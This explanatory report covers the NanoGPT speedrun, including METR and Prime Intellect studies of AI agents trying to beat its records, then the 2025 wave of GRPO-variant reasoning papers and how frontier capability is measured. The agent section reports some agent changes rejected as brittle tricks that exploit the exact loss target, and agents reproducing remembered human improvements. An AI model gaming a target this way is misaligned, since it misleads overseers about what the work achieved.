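Gains reported in different papers are hard to add up because each team picks its own model, data and point of comparison. The NanoGPT speedrun mostly avoids this problem. It is a public contest, set up by Keller Jordan, to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to the copy of the contest's page at Ecosyste.ms, the model has 124 million active parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. That loss is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 27 equally likely ones. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 performed about as well.

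Everyone works on the same training program. Someone who finds a way to speed it up publishes the changed code and the run logs, and if the maintainer accepts the change, the next person starts from there. Nobody can win by buying more chips. Contestants also can't win by beating a badly tuned older method, as several optimizer papers did, because they have to beat the current record.

Two machines of the same type can differ slightly in speed, so contestants re-run the current record themselves and count only the difference between that run and their new version. In an example from a July 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's re-run took 86.74. The new version took 86.22 seconds, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds, to 85.58.

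### From 45 minutes to 40 seconds

The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was about three minutes, a 15-fold speedup in eight months. It then barely moved for half a year. The next three changes, all to how the processors exchange data, only cut the time from 180.8 seconds to 178, according to *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which lists every record since January 2025.

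Contestants kept lowering the record, although one reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post about this later progress, recalled an impression that the contest had saturated. The post attributes about 19 seconds of the savings in those three months to machine-learning ideas, such as varying how far back in the text the model looks during training. It attributes about 9 more to engineering, such as fetching the next batch of text while the chips were still working on the last one.

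The record time halved about every two months at first. The next halving took 14 months, bringing the record to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. The one after that took about seven months, and the record was down to 39.9 seconds by late October.

### Borrowed and invented ideas

In April 2026, METR published a classification of the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. With help from an AI coding assistant, METR's analyst went through the code for each record and judged where its main idea came from.

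| Origin | Meaning | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | taken directly from a paper or software library | Flash Attention 3, a faster way to compute part of the network | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted | existing work with significant changes | a pattern of shortcuts from an older network design | 3.0-fold |
| Invented | the core idea began in the contest | the Muon optimizer | 1.6-fold |

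Speedups multiply because each record shortens the time left by the one before. The three figures multiply to 32, which differs from the total of 31 only because of rounding. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for 55 percent of the gain and invented ones for 14 percent.

METR also graded each idea by depth, or how non-obvious it was. A shallow change might be a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the program uses, or a better value for one setting. A moderate change, such as raising the batch size in three stages, takes expertise to work out. Deep changes are novel or are adapted from an unexpected source. One is Bigram Hash Embedding, which adds stored values for each pair of neighbouring tokens to the signals inside the network. METR reserves its top grade, breakthrough, for new research that others adopt widely.

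Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast, and all the deeper changes added a factor of only 1.5. One contestant set a record with a 30 percent speedup, essentially by switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that had just come out. Other people had done the difficult work of building the tool, and the contestant saw that it would help here.

Much of the early pace came from adding techniques that researchers already knew but the starting program lacked, which occupied contestants for the first eight months. Only one of the first 20 records, the one for Muon, used a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach, which both find that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7 a year since 2019. Most of the contest's 15-fold gain in eight months came from catching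 up with those earlier improvements.

One analyst graded the records, and another would probably put some in different categories. Those changes would be less likely to erase the large gap between imported and invented ideas, because much of the total speedup came from early records that applied well-known techniques.

### How Muon works and who adopted it

Unlike AdamW, Muon adjusts a layer's parameters together. As *muon muonclip* (2026) explains, it keeps a running average of recent adjustments as a matrix, or grid of numbers. This average would typically change the layer a lot in a few directions and only a little in many others. Muon makes these changes roughly equal in size before applying them, so the layer also learns from the small ones.

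Calculating exactly equal strengths would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength s is above 1, and then repeatedly replaces each strength using a formula:

new s = 3.4445 s − 4.775 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then fluctuates between roughly 0.7 and 1.1. The program gets this result by multiplying matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly, so it doesn't need to calculate each strength separately.

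Keller Jordan introduced Muon in the contest's third record. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported that it improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. If so, all the other invented ideas up to March 2026 together contributed only a factor of about 1.2.

Muon has since spread well beyond the speedrun. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version, MuonClip, to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. METR also lists GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, as trained with Muon. PyTorch now includes Muon, with an option to scale its weight adjustments the way Moonshot does. With this option, a team can reuse the learning rate it already tuned for AdamW, so switching takes much less work.

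Few contestants had joined when Muon appeared, since only two records came before it, but later contestants tested it thoroughly. They had good reason to replace it if they could find something faster, yet for well over a year they mostly refined it. In 2025, for example, one contestant swapped its formula for a newer one called Polar Express and saved 0.3 percent.

### Why a faster time can matter little elsewhere

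The switch to FlexAttention and the invention of Muon saved similar proportions of the training time, but FlexAttention was an existing tool, while Muon gave other labs a method they did not have. Contest times alone therefore can't show how important an improvement is elsewhere, since that depends on whether others already had it. They show only how much it added to what the program had at the time.

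Some records also exploit details specific to the contest. One adjusted a limit to suit how documents are distributed in FineWeb. Another stopped the model from assigning any probability to impossible continuations during the final test. These changes do make the program reach its target sooner, but they offer little to anyone training a different model.

Model size is a further obstacle, and re-tests of Muon have given conflicting results on whether its advantage shrinks in larger models. Adoption by outside labs is therefore a useful test of an idea from the speedrun, because a lab that spends millions of dollars on a training run has a strong reason to leave out an optimizer that doesn't work.

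The test is slow, however. Muon has had two years to spread. Paired Head Attention, which METR calls a novel mechanism with no clear precedent, saved 3.1 percent around the start of 2026, and the large models that might use it take months to plan and train. Because METR's definition of a breakthrough includes wide adoption, recent ideas could hardly have qualified. A count of breakthroughs over time would therefore seem to show a decline in invention even if there had been none.

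### What another 1 percent costs

METR's July study estimates how much work the records took. Two prolific contributors described six of their records, which together saved 9.8 percent and took about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1 percent. One change took five hours and saved 1.3 percent, while the Polar Express change took 16 hours and saved 0.3 percent.

For the remaining records, METR used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate from the code and discussions how long an experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates came to about 10 hours per 1 percent. On the six records with human figures, the model's estimates were too low, so METR multiplied all of its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1 percent costs roughly $2,500. The estimate for the whole contest up to April 2026 is 1,650 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person.

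From January 2025 to April 2026, each further 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours, even as the program became about twice as fast. This puts β, the growth equation's measure of how fast ideas get harder to find, near zero. With a β of 1, the time needed would have doubled to 32 hours by the end. METR was surprised by the result and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

A 1 percent improvement cost less in the first eight months, only about $200, because most of the work behind the early records had already gone into papers and libraries that contestants could use for free. METR estimates that a 1 percent improvement takes about two hours with an idea imported from existing work and about eight times as long with a new one. So the cost jumped once, when easy ideas to import ran low, and then stayed level.

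The evidence that the effort per 1 percent gain stayed level during this stretch is weak. The AI judge's estimates matched the contributors' own accounts poorly. It estimated about seven hours for a small change that had taken its contributor 40 hours of reading and experiments. METR found no trend in the estimates and noted that they varied from record to record, so the judge was not simply repeating one number. But random guesses would also vary without a trend. Since the average gain per record was steady too, such guesses would make the effort per 1 percent look constant even if the actual effort had changed.

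The interviews independently support the finding, though they come from only two people. Both said that experience had not made them quicker at finding improvements. Their explanation was that their tools and intuition got better while the remaining ideas got scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If they are right, ideas may have become harder to find after all.

Much of the work also doesn't show up in the code. The contributor who devised Paired Head Attention spent about three days of a Christmas break trying some 30 ideas, most of which failed. The same person estimated spending another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking with other contestants. METR left out these hours, which alone would add 30 percent to its total. The figures also exclude people who tried for weeks and never set a record, and the researchers whose papers contestants borrowed from.

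Money for computing seems to have mattered much less. Each of the two contributors used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. Money matters less with such a small model because a contestant can try something in minutes on a single processor.

### How much of the crowd did the work

Ten of the 38 people who had set records by April 2026 produced 90 percent of the total speedup. METR's two interviewees had set 25 of the 82 records but produced only 12 percent of the speedup, probably because most of the largest gains came earlier.

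METR finds the concentration somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the estimate of hours doesn't leave out a large group of contributors. But the figure covers only people who succeeded. Many others may have tried the same ideas and given up, and their hours would also count toward the crowd's total effort.

We also can't tell from METR's numbers whether more people would have made faster progress. The calculation treats every hour of work as equally useful however many people are working at once, which means it assumes that λ, or parallelizability, is 1. Estimating λ would require knowing how many people were active each month and how often they duplicated each other's experiments. Duplication is probably less of a problem in the contest than in most fields, because everyone can see the latest code and build on it the same day. Unsuccessful experiments are much less visible, so several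 contestants may still try the same bad idea.

### The end of steady progress

Between January 2025 and April 2026, no single record cut the training time by more than 8 percent. Later in 2026, one record cut the time by 41 percent, from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. It combined several changes, including less precise arithmetic, a shallower network and a very large table of word patterns.

In October, Brunborg cut the time again, to 6.7 seconds. The machine that holds the eight graphics processors also has ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

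The hints help a small network with text that otherwise appears too rarely for it to learn. For example, the test text contains passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On passages like these, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. Most of the overall improvement, however, comes from ordinary text and common short phrases.

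This was a larger proportional gain than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. At 16 hours per 1 percent, it would have taken about 2,800 hours, well over METR's estimate for the entire contest up to April. That rate had been steady for 15 months, but it evidently did little to predict what someone could do with a resource that the other contestants had left unused.

It is not yet clear whether the method is a fundamental advance. The contest measures only the loss, so it doesn't distinguish between words the model looks up and words it has learned to predict. Such a table might help larger models with rare facts, or its benefit might shrink because larger models remember more on their own. Brunborg published the method only at the end of October 2026, so it is too early to judge it by whether other labs adopt it.

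### What AI agents have added

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) was an early attempt to measure how well AI agents could do this work. Researchers gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the speedup of the next, sometimes with hints as detailed as a short paper explaining the idea. In 6,840 runs covering 19 records, the models of the time struggled.

By early 2026, AI agents were helping to set new records. METR counts four such records, each with a human co-contributor, and according to Brunborg's list none of them cut training time by more than 1.3 percent. METR graded all four as shallow or moderate, but says recent human records looked much the same. One agent, Station, found that one of the program's settings had been having no effect, an error that people had missed for months.

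For its July study, METR had six models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each had up to five days, $10,000 and 32 graphics processors. The apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was noise that disappeared when METR re-ran their programs. Of the two newest, Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent.

METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the doubtful estimate of human effort. If a person could save 1 percent for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if the same saving cost $10,000, the horizon would be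 $14,400.

The contest's maintainer reviewed ten of the two models' changes and would have accepted seven, though four of those were unlikely to help other models much. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads text, which the model found by measuring where the program spent its time. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs". Two of the three rejected changes were brittle tricks that exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost low enough.

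Agents have gone further on another track of the contest, where the design and data stay fixed and contestants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps by changing the optimizer and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or enforce the rules.

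### Did the agents copy people's records?

The agents in the May experiment could read human contestants' posts and depended on them. An important part of Opus's best method was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had just proposed. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Models can also copy known improvements from memory. METR first started some agents from a record set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and reproduced changes that people had made after that date. METR did not count those runs as evidence. It chose the March 2026 record for the main study partly because none of the models it tested could describe anything that came after that record, so the modest gains there were probably real discoveries.

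In August 2026, Prime Intellect tried to remove the most direct route for copying by running 18 models without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human result, still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent.

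None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked all resembled published ones, and the models may have learned about some of these during training. It is therefore fair to object to calling the results inventions, but human contestants also made their largest gains with imported ideas. An agent that can pick the right known technique, tune it and combine it with others can already do much of what made the speedrun fast.

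Agents did worse on NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, where they recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress, according to Prime Intellect. They had about 2.7 days and no internet access, whereas Fable 5's best run lasted 8.7 days and had closed only about 41 percent of the gap after the first day. The tasks, models and starting points also differ, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

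Prime Intellect found that most of the models in its August experiment had similar ideas, and that the better ones ran more careful experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed it for a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had helped it set its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together, and one late re-test saved 31 steps.

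## The rush of papers on reasoning models in 2025

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, and published its training method. Many researchers then tried the method on small models and proposed improvements.

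Nobody seems to have counted all the papers that followed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) came out about three months after R1 and already listed eight new training algorithms, along with studies of training data, rewards, and uses in programming, medicine and image understanding. ICLR's counts of accepted papers on reinforcement learning are only a rough guide, because they also include work on games and robots.

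### What a variant changes

The training uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer. R1's algorithm, which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024, is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) amounts to four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
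2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's "advantage".
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A rule called clipping stops pushing a token further once its probability has moved too far, for example by 20 percent. A penalty also keeps the model close to its original version.

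If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

An older algorithm, PPO, estimates how well the model should do with a second network, often about as large as the model itself. As *SALT* (2026) explains, GRPO saves that memory and computation by using the group's average instead. Most later proposals make smaller changes:

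| Variant | Change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and treats answer length differently |
| DAPO | sets separate upper and lower clipping limits, and replaces questions on which every answer got the same reward |
| GSPO | measures the change in probability for a whole answer instead of each token |
| CISPO | caps a token's weight in training instead of ignoring the token once it passes the limit |
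| MC-GRPO | compares each answer with the group's median instead of its average |

The first change in the table, for example, affects which questions count most. Without the division, a question that the model gets right once in 16 attempts has about a quarter as much influence as one it gets right half the time, compared with about half as much with the division. A researcher could reasonably prefer either, and a field could easily produce dozens of such choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, sorts the variants by five places where they can differ and describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two of these changed.

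### Thirty exam questions

Many of the papers reported scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the number of questions the same model gets right can easily change by one or two between runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points. Many of the new methods started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a later test, that model averaged 28.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If ten teams each make a useless change to this model and test it once, the best result will on average seem to show a gain of about 7 points.

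The test setup also affects scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2 percent with one testing program and 17.7 percent with another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models on the same type of machine, with settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs on the small exams and three on larger benchmarks such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Averaging ten runs cuts a standard deviation of 4.8 points to about 1.5.

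| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (starting model)** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
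| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |

R1-Distill is a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written solutions. Of seven attempts to make it more accurate with reinforcement learning, only DeepScaleR gave clear improvements across the benchmarks. The gains of 10 to 15 percent reported for the Open-RS models disappeared on retesting.

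Reinforcement learning worked much better when it started from a model without such training. It raised the MATH-500 scores of the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 12 to 19 points, far more than noise would explain. Hochlehnert and colleagues still call the results sobering, because the instruction-tuned versions from Qwen's developer, Alibaba, had usually done at least as well. They also suspect overfitting, since several methods helped on the 2024 exam but barely on the 2025 one. That is plausible for Oat-Zero but less so for Open Reasoner Zero, which gained about 16 points on both exams.

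Distillation, which in this case meant training on solutions written by larger reasoning models, worked more reliably. OpenThinker, a distilled model built on Qwen's instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, scored 30.5 percent on AIME 2024, 26.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 88.3 percent on MATH-500.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly, each time with a worse reward. Every run used GRPO for 300 steps, and only the reward changed between runs.

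| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. They did little for other families of models. The two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested two recently published training methods on ten models. Both methods worked on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others.

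Many papers based their conclusions mainly or only on Qwen models, which were strong at mathematics and free to download. This weakens their combined evidence. If twenty teams each improve the same model with a different reward, they may all be measuring one peculiarity of that model.

Part of the gain also came from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues started from 49.4 percent, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent for the same model with better settings. Measured from the higher score, the gain is only about 14 points from correct rewards and about 6 from coin flips. These figures are rough because the two groups tested differently. But Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model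 did when tested properly. Training had apparently taught those models to cope with an awkward prompt or answer format, but a researcher could have fixed the prompt or format without training.

### Why noise could help

Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to clipping. Random rewards should push each token's probability up about as often as down. But suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and clipping sets limits 20 percent above and below that. If the probability falls below the lower limit of 0.68, clipping cancels any further push down. The upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never cancels a push up, and on balance the probability rises. A token with a probability of 0.5 can pass both limits, so the two effects roughly cancel. Training on random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

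For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was writing a solution as code without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. At the start, answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 percent. At those rates, using code on every question would have raised the overall score only from 49.4 to 60.9 percent, about half the reported gain. Something else must have contributed, and better formatting is an obvious candidate.

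*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model's training data included the test questions. The researchers gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the questions, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model of similar size. It also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the incomplete questions. It completed 20 percent of the questions from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025 or another set of new questions.

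Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have memorised them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made the model's performance collapse.

The leak is hard to dispute, but the second experiment does not prove that it caused the gains. Long calculations differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for answers that were nearly right. Their explanation also relies on the same clipping effect as Shao and colleagues' explanation, and the two groups mostly disagree about whether clipping strengthened a useful habit or memorised answers.

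Memorization also cannot explain all the gains from correct rewards. Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of a leak on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Yet three methods that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13 to 18 points on Minerva in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test.

Researchers were still arguing about random rewards in 2026. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the network's layers and supports the memorised-answers explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though the model almost never wrote code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran a broader test. In one set of results, from 12 checkpoints (copies saved during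 a model's initial training), correct rewards raised the score at 11 checkpoints, while random rewards raised it in 28 of 96 tests and lowered it in 59.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even if a gain holds up across repeated runs and against a fair starting score, the model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these two possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

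The trained models did better on every benchmark with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models more reliable at what they can already do but narrows the range of problems they can solve. Distilled models, by contrast, beat the original at every number of attempts.

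An original model that can guess hundreds of times might reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Results were similar on programming tasks, where guessing is almost impossible because the code has to pass tests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless favour a stricter measure that requires valid reasoning as well as a right answer, and argue that training improves models' scores on it.

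Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes work arguing that prolonged training on varied subjects does extend what a model can solve. The experiment, ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps.

The average can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some that the original had failed in all 256 attempts. Over time, the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems, which offset these gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more of the difficult problems within 256 attempts than the original did.

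The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the starting model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added abilities only if the initial training had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Models have already read so much school and competition mathematics that they have little room left to improve at it. Agents that have to search for information may have more to learn. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen.

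These replies answer the broad claim that such training can't add abilities. They do much less to defend the typical paper of early 2025, which trained a small model briefly on familiar mathematics and reported the score from a single attempt. Because someone who asks a model a question usually can't check 256 answers, higher reliability is still a real gain, though often an incremental one.

### Which changes lasted

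Yue and colleagues also ran six of the algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, under the same conditions. They measured how far each trained model's single-attempt score fell short of the share of problems the original model could solve within 256 attempts. The shortfall was 43.9 points for GRPO and 42.6 for the best algorithm, so using the best algorithm instead of GRPO reduced it by only 1.3 points.

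Small experiments might miss differences that appear with more training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to look for them. They fitted each method's results to an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of answers the model gets right at the start, A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited training, and C is the compute used so far. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With a B of 2, a method reaches 80 percent of its possible gain at twice M and 99 percent at ten times M. A method with a low M can look best in a short test but do worse in the long run if its ceiling is lower.

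They tried one change at a time on a model with 8 billion parameters. Whether they divided by the standard deviation, which is where Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO, made almost no difference. GSPO and CISPO had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO. Calculating the last layer more precisely, to correct for slight rounding differences between the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They estimated the margin of error on a ceiling at about 0.02 from three repeats of their final recipe.

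That recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods. When Khatri and colleagues removed one part at a time, most versions still reached nearly the same ceiling but took longer. Even the higher-precision arithmetic hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other parts were in place, though it still helped a larger one. Gains measured separately overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations of the transformer. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours closely predicted the second half, so researchers can use such curves to compare variants before committing to a run that long.

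The study covers mainly mathematics and measures the ceiling on held-out questions from the same collection as the training questions. Within those limits, it gives the clearest picture of what the rush produced. Some parts of ScaleRL came from companies training large models. MiniMax, a Chinese company, had introduced CISPO and identified the rounding problem while building its M1 model. The French company Mistral had trained its Magistral model with a faster method that generates answers and trains at the same time. DAPO's separate clipping limits had become a common default, and large training runs had often dropped GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model.

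A study of a related method suggests that the pattern is not limited to GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and it also has many variants. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 of them under identical conditions and found none significantly better than the original, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, 20 useless variants would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 percent threshold. The study also compared broader training methods and found that their ranking changed between models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

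Training language models at large scale on problems with checkable answers was a fundamental advance, since it carried over from mathematics to programming and agents. But o1 and R1 had shown this before the rush began, and the papers that followed mostly refined the method. They produced a few improvements that large labs adopted and a great many apparent gains. There is little sign that the number of variants sped up progress in the leading models, whose scores also rose because companies spent far more on this training. Khatri and colleagues put the increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to its successor, o3, at more than tenfold.

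The field did find its mistakes quickly. R1 and Qwen were free to download and many teams shared their code, so outsiders could re-test the main claims within months. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML in 2026 recommends that future papers test several families of models and include a run with spurious rewards for comparison. Many university groups can do both, and can also repeat a short exam ten times. It is much harder for them to find out whether a variant raises the ceiling, since Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 processor-hours for each run in which they removed one part of ScaleRL.

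## The faster rise in frontier model capabilities since 2024

The strongest AI models come from a handful of companies and have improved faster since 2024. Many more people now work on AI, so having many researchers on the same problems is one possible cause. But over the same period the companies also bought more compute, began training reasoning models, concentrated on tasks with checkable answers and used AI for more of their own research.

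### Two ways to measure the frontier

A single benchmark can't show a change of pace over several years. Weak models all score close to zero on it, strong ones all score close to 100 percent, and models now get from one end to the other quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way around this, which Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind. They combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale by giving each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. An S-shaped curve connects these numbers to the scores:

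expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, one two units better scores 88 percent, and one four units better scores 98 percent. The last two units represent as much progress as the first two but add only 10 points to the score. Because some models were tested on more than one benchmark, a program can find the values that best fit all the scores. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

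Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The index reduces each model to one number, and a model's score goes up if the company tunes it to the benchmarks.

METR uses a different scale, the time horizon. Fox explains the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take human experts, and the model itself may finish them in minutes.

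Researchers usually plot the logarithm of the horizon, so that steady doubling gives a straight line. On a plot in minutes, a rise from 5 to 10 one year and from 10 to 20 the next would look like acceleration, although the horizon doubled both times. The capabilities index has no natural unit. Any finding of acceleration therefore depends partly on the scale used.

Epoch AI lists both measures for several leading models:

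| Model | Released | Index score | Time horizon, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (later version) | November 2024 | 129.8 | 9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 |
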